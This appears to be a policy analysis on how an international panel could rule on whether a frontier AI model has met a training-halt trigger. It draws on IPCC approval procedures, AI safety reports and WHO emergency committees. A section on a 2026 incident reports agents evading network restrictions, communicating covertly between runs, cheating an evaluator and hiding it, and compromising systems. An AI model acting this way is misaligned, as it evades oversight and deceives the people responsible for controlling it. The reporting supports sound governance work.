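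Anthropic had used the same standard for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It applied its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of security and anti-misuse measures, without having established that the model had passed the threshold requiring them. Anthropic was concerned that the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the model as "close enough that we can’t rule it out" in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*. In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if further tests cleared the model.

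In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns AI that can do AI research, but added a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out. A company can report both a finding and a doubt about it, but a halt panel would need to know beforehand which one determines its ruling.

The standard becomes usable once the agreement states how small the probability must be before the panel may rule a crossing out. OpenAI's August announcement gave no such figure. Each possible figure implies a view about costs:

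| The panel rules out a crossing at or below | The IPCC's term for that range | Implied cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Very unlikely | 9 times |
| 0.05 | Extremely unlikely (an optional extra term) | 19 times |
| 0.01 | Exceptionally unlikely | 99 times |

A company can use a low ruling probability when a yes leads to better security and some delay. A false alarm that stops a multi-billion-dollar training run does much more harm, so the same figure would be justified only if a miss were also much more harmful. This suggests using two ruling probabilities, one for a full halt and one for a short pause for more testing. If an unnecessary halt and a missed one would do equal harm, the ruling probability for a halt is 0.50. An unnecessary pause might do a ninth as much harm as an unnecessary halt. If the pause prevented the same harm as a halt, its ruling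 probability would be 0.10. In practice a pause prevents only the harm that would have happened while it lasted, so the figure should be somewhat higher. OpenAI's sequence was similar, with precautions in August and the finding in September.

### When the tests are weak

Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a model is cleared only if a test can produce strong evidence that it has not crossed. Weak tests cannot do this. Suppose the panel starts at 0.10 again and compares the earlier test with a poor one that flags 60% of models that have crossed and 40% of those that have not:

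| Result | Probability after the good test | Probability after the poor test |
|---|---|---|
| The test flags the model | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| The test does not flag the model | 0.01 | 0.07 |

If the panel rules out a crossing only at a probability of 0.05 or below, it will rule yes after the poor test whatever the result, but a clean result on the good test can still clear the model. At a limit of 0.01, even the good test cannot clear it, because the exact probability after a clean result is 0.014. Models close to the threshold are even harder to clear. If the panel starts at 0.50, a clean result on the good test lowers the probability only to 0.11, which means yes under all three limits in the earlier table.

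A very high ruling probability has the opposite fault. With a ruling probability of 0.90 and a starting point of 0.10, the panel would need three positive results in a row from independent tests as good as the first one to answer yes. Poor tests would almost guarantee a no, so a developer would gain by keeping the tests poor. Under "cannot rule out", the developer gains by helping to build good tests, which is the best argument for that standard. But there may be no known way to build a good test for a new capability, in which case every frontier model would get a yes. States would probably stop honouring the agreement long before that happened.

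Before running a test, the panel can check whether the result could change its ruling by working out what its probability would be after each possible result. If all of these probabilities fall on the same side of the ruling probability, it cannot. The panel should then say that its answer rests on its starting estimate, and ask for a better test or the short pause.

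## Government review of the panel's text

Suppose the five-member panel estimates a 0.53 probability that a model has met the 24-hour trigger, and the halt agreement sets the ruling probability at 0.50. The draft ruling therefore ends, "The threshold has been crossed." The government of the country where the developer is headquartered will want to see that sentence before the public does, and may well want to change it. The procedure that the agreement copies determines whether it can.

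### How IPCC governments approve a summary

The IPCC (2013) prescribes these steps for a major report:

1. **Scoping.** A meeting of experts, whom governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's own bureau nominate, drafts an outline. The member governments decide whether to go ahead, and agree the scope, outline, schedule and budget.
2. **Choosing authors.** The bureau of the working group responsible picks them from the lists of nominees, and may add experts it knows through their publications.
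3. **Expert review.** The authors write a first draft from the published literature, setting out rival views that have significant scientific support. Other experts normally get eight weeks to comment.
4. **Government and expert review.** Both groups get at least eight weeks to comment on the revised draft. Each government sends a single set of comments.
5. **Written comments on the summary.** Governments comment once more on the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials will read.
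6. **Approval.** Delegates go through the summary line by line at a meeting. The authors attend, and check that it still agrees with the full report.
7. **Acceptance.** The whole IPCC accepts the report. It cannot change a summary that the working group has approved.

Governments approve only the summary. They "accept" the chapters, which means they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced without having discussed each line. The authors remain responsible for the chapters, but the rules allow them to change the text after acceptance to match the summary, as long as they list the changes. Negotiating the summary can therefore change at least the wording of the chapters too.

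No government has a formal veto. Under the IPCC's (2013) principles, delegates must do their best to reach consensus. If they fail, the differing views must be explained and, on request, recorded. In practice, delegates often find it easier to delete the disputed sentence.

### What approval does to a text

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the drafts that governments received with the final versions of eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth rounds of reports. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. The paper also classifies every revision to the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change. The summary's authors made 598 of the 886 revisions before the approval meeting, largely to improve clarity and scientific rigour. Policy relevance accounted for 15% of the purposes of the 288 revisions made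 at the meeting, compared with 6% for the earlier ones.

Chris Field, one of the researchers, had co-chaired the group that produced that summary, so the classification is partly an insider's account of his own work. The word counts are safer evidence. They show what happened to some of the most sensitive passages in the fifth round:

| Passage | Words in the draft | Words in the final summary |
|---|---|---|
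| The apparent pause in warming | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions | 677 | 233 |
| Box on "dangerous" climate change, impacts summary | 445 | 593 |
| Box on "dangerous" climate change, synthesis report | 156 | 0 |

Government review usually added explanation and qualifications to contested passages, and it shortened or deleted a few. Such changes would do more harm to a ruling on a halt trigger than to an assessment, whose full chapters remain available. Deletion would leave no ruling, and a hundred words of qualifications might make it unclear whether the panel had found that the trigger was met.

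### The 2014 dispute

The best-known deletions came in April 2014, when governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions. The draft had figures grouping countries by region or income. These showed that industrialised countries had contributed most to emissions since the industrial revolution, but upper-middle-income countries accounted for most of the recent growth. Neither group liked what this implied for the climate negotiations due in Paris the following year. Pidcock (2014) explains in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* that delegates took the material out when they could not agree and time ran short.

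Mach and colleagues counted three figures and ten figure panels that were removed. The material stayed in the full report, and some of the figures stayed in its Technical Summary, which the researchers write without governments, according to the blog Stochastic Trend (2014).

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the report's lead authors, complained that governments had rejected any text that conflicted with their negotiating positions. He said one section had lost almost 75% of its text, according to National Geographic (2014). By the table's count, the section on international cooperation, presumably the same one, lost 66%.

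Three articles in *Science* that July drew different lessons. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, who had all helped write the report, objected that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of review. Victor told KPBS (2014), a Californian broadcaster, that policymakers had "over-stepped their bounds". Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and his colleague Jan Minx replied that the summary was still consistent with the science, because authors had taken part throughout. They wanted scientists to act as mapmakers, who show the possible routes, and policymakers as navigators, who choose one, according to PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a release from Edenhofer's research institute. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had also helped write the report, thought that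 the IPCC should address the politics of how it presents data, and that approval was worth keeping because it sets the IPCC apart from ordinary technical reports.

I think Victor and Edenhofer disagree less than it seems. Authors at the meeting can stop governments from inserting false statements but not from deleting true ones. Edenhofer was defending the accuracy of the text that remained, while Victor was complaining about the deletions.

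Governments that strongly object to a finding don't always keep it out of the summary. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the finding that warming rises almost in proportion to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, but it was approved, reportedly as the last part of the IPCC's summary to get through. The authors had heard in advance that some governments disliked the finding and had prepared the supporting chapter carefully, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea reached the IPCC. But in 2023 Finland wanted a summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the line was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

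### The case for approval

A government that has agreed to every line of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later as just the scientists' opinion. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*, a study of how well politicians know the IPCC's findings, describes approval as a way to secure governments' buy-in, since they also agree to treat the reports as definitive. Field called the process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, because scientists find out whether their explanations work and governments help sharpen them.

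Governments that approve a panel's summary may still withhold support for its report. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from formally welcoming that report.

A halt needs government support more than a climate report does, because the developer's own government would probably have to enforce it. If that government had approved the sentence "The threshold has been crossed", it could hardly tell the company to carry on. But a government that wasn't already willing to stop the company would probably not approve the sentence, so the approval process is unlikely to produce support in the cases where it would matter most.

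### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments can also delay a report before its authors have finished a draft. Since 2024, they have failed to agree at six consecutive IPCC meetings on when to publish the three main volumes of the seventh assessment. Governments do not usually negotiate a timetable because it is a procedural matter, according to Climate Analytics (2025), a climate research institute.

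Most governments wanted the volumes out in time to inform the second global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in 2028. A few "strenuously objected" at the first of these meetings and blocked a decision, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC: Governments split on 'accelerated' climate reports*. AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, China and India among those pushing for 2029. They argue that developing countries need more time to work through thousands of pages. Ministers from 35 countries, mostly European and small-island states, instead blamed "entrenched interests".

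The demand for more time has some basis, since the IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025. But the least developed countries, which ought to gain most from a slower schedule, complained that delay could keep the latest science out of the stocktake, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions*. Zambia suggested keeping the 2028 date and protecting smaller delegations in other ways, such as preventing the review periods from overlapping.

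In Addis Ababa in October 2026, IPCC delegates narrowed seven options for the timetable of the seventh assessment report (AR7) to four, with due dates for the last volume ranging from September 2028 to July 2029. The chair, Jim Skea, then suspended the session (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). When it resumed online in the first week of December, governments agreed a 2027 budget, which lets work continue, but put off the timetable again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

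A state that could not change the wording of a halt ruling might get much the same result by refusing to agree on a date or a budget. The agreement would have to fix both in advance so that no government could reopen them when a particular model came up.

### Two AI panels that governments cannot edit

Governments have advisers on the International AI Safety Report, but no vote on its text. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a web page on the report's principles and procedures, describes their job as advising the chair. The procedures call for efforts to reach consensus, and the report can note dissenting views if differences remain. An adviser who disagrees with a finding may therefore be able to have an objection published, but not to remove the finding.

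The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI goes further. It says its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all member states, where governments can argue about the report only after it is finished.

Even if governments don't have to approve the panel's text, members can soften it among themselves. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish how it decides when members disagree, what it counts as consensus and how it treats minority views. Publishing these rules matters more when nobody else checks the text, because without them outsiders couldn't tell whether the evidence justified a cautious finding or members had softened it.

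*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a design between the two before the UN settled on its own. An advisory council of 40 states would review the annual report and could add dissenting footnotes. It could also amend the wording, with a two-thirds vote for each amendment, and would approve the final report by two-thirds if it could not reach consensus. No single state could block a sentence, but a group of states could.

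### The 24-hour ruling under each design

| Design | What the developer's government can do about "The threshold has been crossed" | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC approval | Refuse to agree until the others soften or delete it | No ruling |
| International AI Safety Report | Object through its adviser and ask for the dissent to appear | The ruling stands, perhaps with a dissent |
| UN panel | Criticise it after publication | The ruling stands |
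| Council of 40 states (Morse and colleagues) | Amend it with 27 votes, or block approval with 14 | Depends on its allies |

Under the IPCC's procedure, the government could propose replacing the ruling with "It is about as likely as not that the model has met the trigger." That correctly describes a probability of 0.53 on the IPCC's scale, so authors checking for consistency would have no grounds to refuse it, even though it does not decide whether the model has met the trigger.

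A rival's government could likewise refuse to approve the sentence "The threshold has not been crossed." Because approval requires consensus, there would then be no ruling, and the outcome would depend on the agreement's default. If training continues until governments approve a finding that the threshold has been crossed, the developer's government gains by refusing. If training stops until they approve a finding that it has not, any rival's government can keep it stopped by refusing.

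The two-thirds rule is better, because the developer's government would need 13 allies on the council to block the text. But the council would still vote on a question of fact, and a country with enough trading partners or military allies could probably find 13. The rules of the two AI panels are much safer for the ruling itself.

### What governments could approve beforehand

The IPCC's scoping stage offers a better model than its final meeting, because governments agree there on what the report will cover before the authors know what they will find. A halt agreement could move all government approval to this stage. States could go line by line through the wording of the question, the scoring rule, the choice of tester, the ruling probability and the panel's voting rule. They could even approve the text of the ruling, with the results left blank:

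> On [date] the panel considered whether [model] had met the agreed trigger. Members voted [number] to [number] that it [has / has not]. They put the probability at [number]. The ruling probability is [number].

After the test, the panel fills in the blanks and publishes the completed text with its members' reasons. Governments that wanted the phrase "about as likely as not" would have had to ask for it before they knew whose model it would help.

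Governments should probably still all get the same few days to review the draft, so that they can point out factual errors or details that would help an attacker. The panel would decide what to change and publish the comments with its replies, as the IPCC does after it accepts a report. A government that still disagreed could attach a signed statement.

The IPCC's technical papers already work roughly like this. Governments comment on them but do not approve them, and the authors finish them in consultation with the IPCC's bureau, which can have differing views recorded in a footnote. But governments elect that bureau, so a halt panel would do better to let any state add its statement without asking permission.

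Early approval would move some of the disputes to the negotiations. IPCC governments argue over outlines too, and some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" in them. The United States and China would know that a trigger would probably affect their own companies first, even if they did not know which company, so they might hold out for a very high threshold or a ruling probability close to 1. Other states could notice this and refuse to sign.

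The method will also need updating, because models outgrow tests quickly, as METR found. If every update needed consensus, any government could again use a veto, blocking the new tasks and leaving the panel with a question it could not answer. One solution is for the panel to propose each update, which would take effect after a month unless two-thirds of the states rejected it. A model already under test would be judged by the old rules, so that nobody could change them to prevent a halt or to force one.

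## How long assessment panels take, and how to shorten it

A ruling on the 24-hour trigger describes one model on the day of its test. Unless the agreement pauses training while the panel works, the developer carries on. If the panel takes a year to find that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer could already have replaced that model with a stronger one.

### Turnaround times

| Publication | Counted from | Published | Time taken |
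|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC sixth assessment, first volume | Governments approve the outline, September 2017 | August 2021 | 47 months |
| IPCC sixth assessment, final synthesis | The same | March 2023 | 66 months |
| IPCC special report on 1.5°C | A UN climate conference requests it, December 2015 | October 2018 | 34 months |
| International AI Safety Report, first full edition | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | January 2025 | 15 months |
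| International AI Safety Report, second full edition | The first edition | February 2026 | 12 months |
| International AI Safety Report, first key update | The first edition | October 2025 | 9 months |
| International AI Safety Report, second key update | The first key update | November 2025 | 6 weeks |
| UN panel, preliminary report | The General Assembly appoints the members, February 2026 | July 2026 | 4.5 months |
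| UN panel, first thematic brief | The attack on Hugging Face ends, 13 July 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 10 weeks |

The table's starting points differ slightly. The IPCC commissions its own regular assessments, so the table counts from the outline. No outside body requested the key updates, which are short supplements to the International AI Safety Report, so the table counts from the previous publication.

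The UN panel's 4.5 months leaves out the time it took to set the panel up. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and took 170 days to appoint its members, so the first report came about ten months after the panel's creation. A UN advisory body had recommended such a panel in September 2024, according to Fudan University, so the report came 21 months after that recommendation.

The IPCC's 1.5°C report took nearly three years, even though the request was fairly narrow. The IPCC accepted the request in April 2016, approved an outline that October and chose the authors early in 2017, so more than a year went by before anybody started writing. The authors then answered some 42,000 review comments before governments approved the summary line by line. The reviews made the report hard to attack, but most of the first year did not. A halt panel could avoid most of that first year if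 the question it must answer were settled beforehand.

Even the faster AI reports have had trouble keeping up with new developments. The text of the first full International AI Safety Report was finalized on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced strong test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them before the report was published in January. The key updates were introduced to address this problem.

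### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The UN panel's first thematic brief is the best available evidence of how fast such a panel can assess a single event. The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI and two outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, published their reports on 26 August. The panel published its brief on 21 September, 70 days after the attack ended and 26 days after the reports.

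So 44 of the 70 days had passed before the panel had the main evidence. The panel may have started drafting earlier, but even a brief finished the day the evidence arrived would have come more than six weeks after the attack. Speeding up the investigation would have saved more time than speeding up the panel's work.

The misbehaviour had also started well before the attack. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page accompanying the brief, describes events from May to July. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems, with no human directing the individual steps. dpa-AFX reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged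 more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool not designed for that purpose.

The panel's main finding was that the agents had worked consistently towards a goal their developers had not given them. Ordinary AI mistakes come from missing knowledge or a misread request, and more competent systems make fewer of them. With this kind of failure, more competence can make things worse because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal, according to passages from the brief that Common Dreams quotes. The panel also found that several layers of protection had failed at once: network isolation, the handling of login credentials, monitoring, and the response.

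In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, Bengio said people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it to do so. A capability threshold such as the 24-hour trigger covers only the ability, whatever goal the model is pursuing.

The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it did not know whether safeguards designed today would still work once agents can understand and plan around them. It made no recommendations, but it reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might borrow.

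The panel also did not rule on a threshold, because nobody had given it one. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* called this a "practical threshold", but the definition gives no number for "reliably". The panel's summary and press release present the incident as a warning but do not declare that it met the definition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, went further when describing largely the same facts, and said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening.

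The 26 days are encouraging but don't prove that a panel could make a ruling in that time. The members ran no tests of their own and relied on the companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and other research. They also needed no government approval and published the text as an "advance unedited version".

### What a delay costs

If time horizons double every d months, a delay of t months multiplies them by

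2^(t/d)

Recent estimates put the doubling time d at about four months. METR's results imply that the horizon at 80% success on software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a 2026 post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also gives roughly four months, down from seven earlier. It reports that Claude models went from tasks of about an hour and a half to tasks of 12 hours in a year, an eightfold increase, or three doublings. The UN panel's preliminary report gave a wider range of four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

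| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 26 days (the brief, counted from the main reports) | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 10 weeks (the brief, counted from the attack) | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months (an annual report) | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 34 months (the 1.5°C report) | 362 times | 29 times |

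If a developer's best model has a 24-hour horizon on the day of the test, then on the four-month doubling trend its best model would manage about 29 hours a month later. After six months it would manage about 68 hours, or more than eight working days.

The drafters could allow for the delay by lowering the trigger. If they want training to stop before models reach 24 hours, and they expect a ruling to take six months, they should set the trigger at 24 / 2.8, or about 8.5 hours. If the panel were as slow as the panel that wrote the 1.5°C report, the trigger would be 24 hours divided by 362, or about four minutes. Anthropic says Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of that length in March 2024. This adjustment allows only for the time the panel takes. The ruling probability is meant to account for a missed crossing being worse than a false alarm.

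These projections assume that the trend holds, and AISI warns that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon on its cybersecurity tasks doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat that trend too. The projections for long delays are the least certain, since 362 times a 12-hour horizon is about two working years, far longer than the tests can measure. The table is most useful for delays of up to about six months, over which even the slower trend nearly doubles the horizon.

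### Ways to shorten a ruling

If states appoint a standing panel before any case comes up, they avoid the kind of delay that lasted 170 days at the UN. But members chosen years in advance may know little about the model they have to judge, and developers have more time to court them. The panel could keep a list of specialists to call in as non-voting advisers.

**Agreeing on questions and tests in advance** would have saved the IPCC ten months on the 1.5°C report, the time between the request and the approved outline. The panel loses accuracy when the tests go out of date. AISI's main set of cybersecurity tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, tasks four times longer than today's best models can handle will be out of date in eight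 months. A panel that relied on them after that could tell that a model had passed the hardest task, but not how far its abilities went beyond it.

**Collecting evidence continuously could shorten assessments.** The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to reconstruct events afterwards. If testers measured every frontier model monthly and developers reported incidents as they happened, a panel would start with most of its evidence in hand. It would also see patterns across companies, which the UN panel pointed out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot on its own. In September, OpenAI announced a system for disclosing such incidents, along with six more cases, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Disclosure can still take weeks. In November, OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier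 an agent had written, but never run, scripts to copy outgoing email secretly.

The trouble with frequent testing is that it gives more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a test wrongly flags 20% of models that have not crossed the threshold, like the good test in the earlier example. If a panel uses it every month on models that never cross, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in a year is

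1 − 0.8^12 = 0.93

Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each flag reduces this to 39%, but the pair of tests would then catch only 81% of real crossings in a given month, down from 90%. Successive versions of a model would tend to cause the same errors on the same test, so there would probably be fewer separate false alarms than these figures imply. Still, a monthly flag should lead to a fuller test and never directly to a halt.

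Routine tests with token limits can also miss a model that has crossed a threshold. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it says that results under this limit understate what the models can do.

A fixed deadline stops members from asking for one more study and stops governments and developers from dragging out the case. The EU's AI Office, for example, has two weeks to deal with a qualified alert. But the panel may have to rule before it has enough results. In the earlier example, one positive test put the panel's estimate at 0.33 and a second raised it to 0.69. If the panel needs an estimate of 0.50 to rule yes, it would rule no under a deadline that leaves time for only one test, and yes under a slightly later one. A short deadline therefore gives more weight to the panel's starting estimate, which favours the developer when that estimate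 is low. The clock should stop whenever the developer is late with the model or its records.

The panel could quickly issue a provisional ruling on partial evidence and review it on a fixed date. The UN panel does something similar with its brief, posting updated versions and keeping the earlier ones available. This works less well for a halt than for a text, because a developer cannot recover the weeks it lost to a false alarm. Members may also be reluctant to reverse a ruling they have defended in public, so at least some of the reviewers should be people who did not vote on it.

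A provisional no is also risky, because a newer version of the model may be more capable. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later a newer one, which completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A panel that had cleared the early version would have needed to review the model again within weeks, even though its name had not changed. A panel should reopen the case whenever a new version does clearly better on the monthly tests, without waiting for the review date.

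### A timetable for the 24-hour trigger

With all five measures in place, an agreement might allow four weeks from the first flag:

1. **Days 1 to 14.** The developer pauses training, and testers run the full set of tasks on its most capable model.
2. **Days 15 to 21.** Members check the disputed runs and privately write down their first estimates.
3. **Days 22 to 25.** Governments and the developer point out factual errors, and the members discuss the case.
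4. **Days 26 to 28.** Members vote, fill in the blanks in the agreed text and publish it with their reasons.
5. **Three months later.** The panel reviews the ruling, with some new members and any new evidence.

The four-week timeline is a guess. The first two weeks look the tightest, because a model's records on three-day tasks are long and someone has to read them to check for cheating. But the pace is plausible for experts, since committees that rule on disease outbreaks and famines also work to short deadlines.

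Without the pause on day 1, the developer's models would improve by about 17% over the four weeks on the current trend. The pause shifts the burden of the delay to the developer, which loses four weeks even if the panel clears the model, while its rivals carry on. The flag therefore has to come from a reasonably good test, and a rival should not be able to trigger one with a complaint.

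## Two panels that already rule on contested emergencies

Two international bodies already give yes-or-no findings at roughly the pace the 24-hour trigger would need. Emergency committees advise the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) on whether an outbreak is an international emergency, and the Famine Review Committee rules on whether a particular place is in famine. Both work from incomplete evidence, and the governments concerned often object.

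### How the WHO declares an emergency

Almost every country has accepted the International Health Regulations, which define a "public health emergency of international concern" by three criteria:

1. The event is extraordinary.
2. It poses a health risk to other countries because the disease could spread across borders.
3. It may need a coordinated international response.

None of these comes with a number, so two careful readers could disagree about "extraordinary" for as long as they liked.

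Under the procedure set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a government must tell WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that might qualify as an emergency. If the Director-General thinks it does qualify, he consults the government. If they agree, he can declare the emergency and then ask a committee which measures to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the question goes to the committee first.

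The Director-General picks the committee from a standing list of experts, and it should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country. The WHO checks members' conflicts of interest for each meeting, according to a WHO presentation (2023). The affected government may present its views but may not ask for a postponement. A halt agreement could usefully apply the same rule to developers. The committee only advises, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

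### Ebola, COVID-19 and mpox

The Democratic Republic of the Congo announced an Ebola outbreak in its north-east on 1 August 2018. The emergency committee met in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and each time advised against declaring an emergency. By the June meeting, the virus had spread to Uganda. The committee accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and might spread to other countries, but it thought a declaration would not improve the response. Its acting chair feared that a declaration would lead to travel and trade restrictions. On 17 July 2019, three days after a case appeared in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border, the committee changed its advice and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency, by which time nearly 1,700 people had died.

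The worry about restrictions was reasonable, since frightened governments do close borders. But the criteria don't include whether a declaration would help. In effect, the members decided whether they should declare an emergency, when the regulations required them to decide whether there was one. A member of a halt panel who thinks a particular halt would do more harm than good will be similarly tempted to find that the model has not crossed the threshold. States can allow for that harm when they set the ruling probability, and a panel that allows for it again in its finding counts it twice.

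The committee was split almost evenly on 22 and 23 January 2020 over whether COVID-19 was an emergency, when China had confirmed 557 cases. Some members thought it was too early, because there were few cases abroad and China was already taking strong measures. Several disliked having to choose between an emergency and nothing, and the committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. When it met again on 30 January, China had confirmed about 7,700 cases and the virus had reached 18 other countries. The committee agreed that this was an emergency, and Tedros declared it that day. An independent review of the pandemic response concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January.

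Eight days is a short delay for an assessment panel, but confirmed cases grew about fourteenfold in that time, partly because China was testing more people.

In June 2022, the committee advised against declaring an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. At that point, 47 countries had reported about 3,000 cases. When the committee met again on 21 July, there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries. Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Tedros declared the emergency two days later, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's backing.

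A halt panel that ruled by majority vote would have answered no. Giving one official the final decision guarantees an answer, but anyone who wants to change the result then has only one person to influence. It is hard to say who was right. Cases fell from that autumn, and the WHO ended the emergency in May 2023 after about 140 reported deaths. But under the criteria, the event had to be extraordinary, and a low death toll doesn't settle whether it was. The developers and governments in a halt agreement could at least check a ruling on a numerical trigger against later tests.

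### How consistent the committees have been

In a 2020 paper in *BMJ Global Health*, Lucia Mullen and colleagues reviewed 66 statements by emergency committees on nine events, looking for the criteria each committee relied on and the reasons it gave. The committees often failed to say which criteria an event had met, and they interpreted the criteria vaguely and inconsistently across events.

The study shows that outsiders couldn't predict a ruling from the text of the regulations. This is a particular problem for a halt agreement, because a developer planning a training run needs to know roughly what would stop it. The study can't show how often the committees were wrong, because no independent standard exists for what counts as an emergency.

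Committees also decline to recommend an emergency declaration more often than their best-known cases suggest. The WHO's committee on MERS, a respiratory disease that first appeared in the Middle East, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 without recommending one.

### The amended regulations and the 2026 Ebola outbreak

WHO member states amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. They added a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. To qualify, a communicable disease that is already an international emergency must also meet four conditions:

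- It has spread widely within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It needs rapid, fair and stronger international action across whole governments and societies.

The members who wanted a middle level in January 2020 had asked for one below an emergency, but the amendments added one above it. A short pause for retesting would give a halt agreement that lower step. The amendments also require the Director-General to publish the committee's membership along with its views, which should make its rulings easier to scrutinise.

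The first Ebola outbreak under the new rules began in the same part of the Congo. The Congo and Uganda announced it on 15 May 2026, and Tedros declared an emergency two days later. He told journalists that no Director-General had done so before convening a committee (WHO, 2026). He had consulted both health ministers and did not have to overrule either country.

The declaration, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), goes through the criteria one at a time, as Mullen and colleagues had wanted. The Congo had only eight confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones, and Tedros acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about the true number. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, two apparently unconnected patients had turned up in Uganda's capital, Kampala, and no approved vaccine existed for this species of the virus. These facts suggested a much larger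 outbreak than anyone had counted. The original statement also listed a laboratory-confirmed case in Kinshasa, which the WHO withdrew the same day after a confirmatory test came back negative, but the ruling did not depend on that case.

The earlier outbreak took 350 days to go from announcement to declaration, and this one took two days. The cases aren't quite alike, since health workers had an experimental vaccine in 2018. Still, the early declaration looks right so far. In August, the WHO (2026) reported 1,129 more confirmed cases and 602 more confirmed deaths in the Congo since 14 August, though wider surveillance explained part of the rise.

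The committee met on 19 May and agreed with Tedros. According to Health Policy Watch, its chair, Lucille Blumberg, said that its "prime aim was to support the decision" and to decide whether this was an emergency, which are two different jobs. To disagree, the committee would have had to ask Tedros to withdraw a two-day-old emergency declaration in the middle of an Ebola epidemic. If a halt agreement lets an official act first, the official should only be able to order the pause, so that the panel still has a real decision to make.

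### What counts as a famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which has nothing to do with the IPCC, is a five-step scale of hunger that UN agencies, aid organisations and governments use. Phase 5 at the level of a whole area is famine, and it has three thresholds:

| Measure | Famine threshold |
|---|---|
| Food | At least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food |
| Acute malnutrition | At least 30% of children under five are too thin for their height |
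| Deaths | At least 2 people in every 10,000 (or 4 in every 10,000 children under five) die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease |

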